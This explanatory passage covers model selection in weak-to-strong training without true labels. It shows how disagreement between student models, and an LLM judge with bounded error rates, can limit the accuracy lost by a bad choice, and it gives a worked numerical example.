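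Even without reliable labels, the disagreement between students limits how much accuracy a bad choice can lose. If two students disagree on 2% of items, their accuracies cannot differ by more than 2 percentage points, whatever the correct labels are. A developer can therefore find each student's largest disagreement with any other student and choose the one for which this is smallest. The chosen student's accuracy can be at most that far below the best student's. This guarantee is useful when the students are similar but weak if some disagree on 30% of items.

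The developer can also use an unreliable judge, such as another language model, if they can limit how unreliable it is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate, instead of treating its verdicts as correct. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

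accuracy = (share accepted − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a developer knows only that the judge's true-positive rate is between 85% and 95% and its false-positive rate is between 10% and 20%. If the judge accepts 82% of one student's answers, that student's accuracy is between 83% and 96%. If it accepts 70% of another's, that student's accuracy is between 67% and 80%, so the first student must be better. With these limits, the order is certain whenever the judge's acceptance rates for two students differ by more than 10 points, even if its error rates differ between the students.

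Most weak-to-strong runs are closer together than that, so the developer would need much tighter limits or a reason to think that the judge treats the students alike. Both are hard to get without true labels. A judge that shares the supervisor's bias would accept more wrong answers from the students that copied that bias. Such a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm, as Canavan and colleagues warn about unsupervised methods in general.
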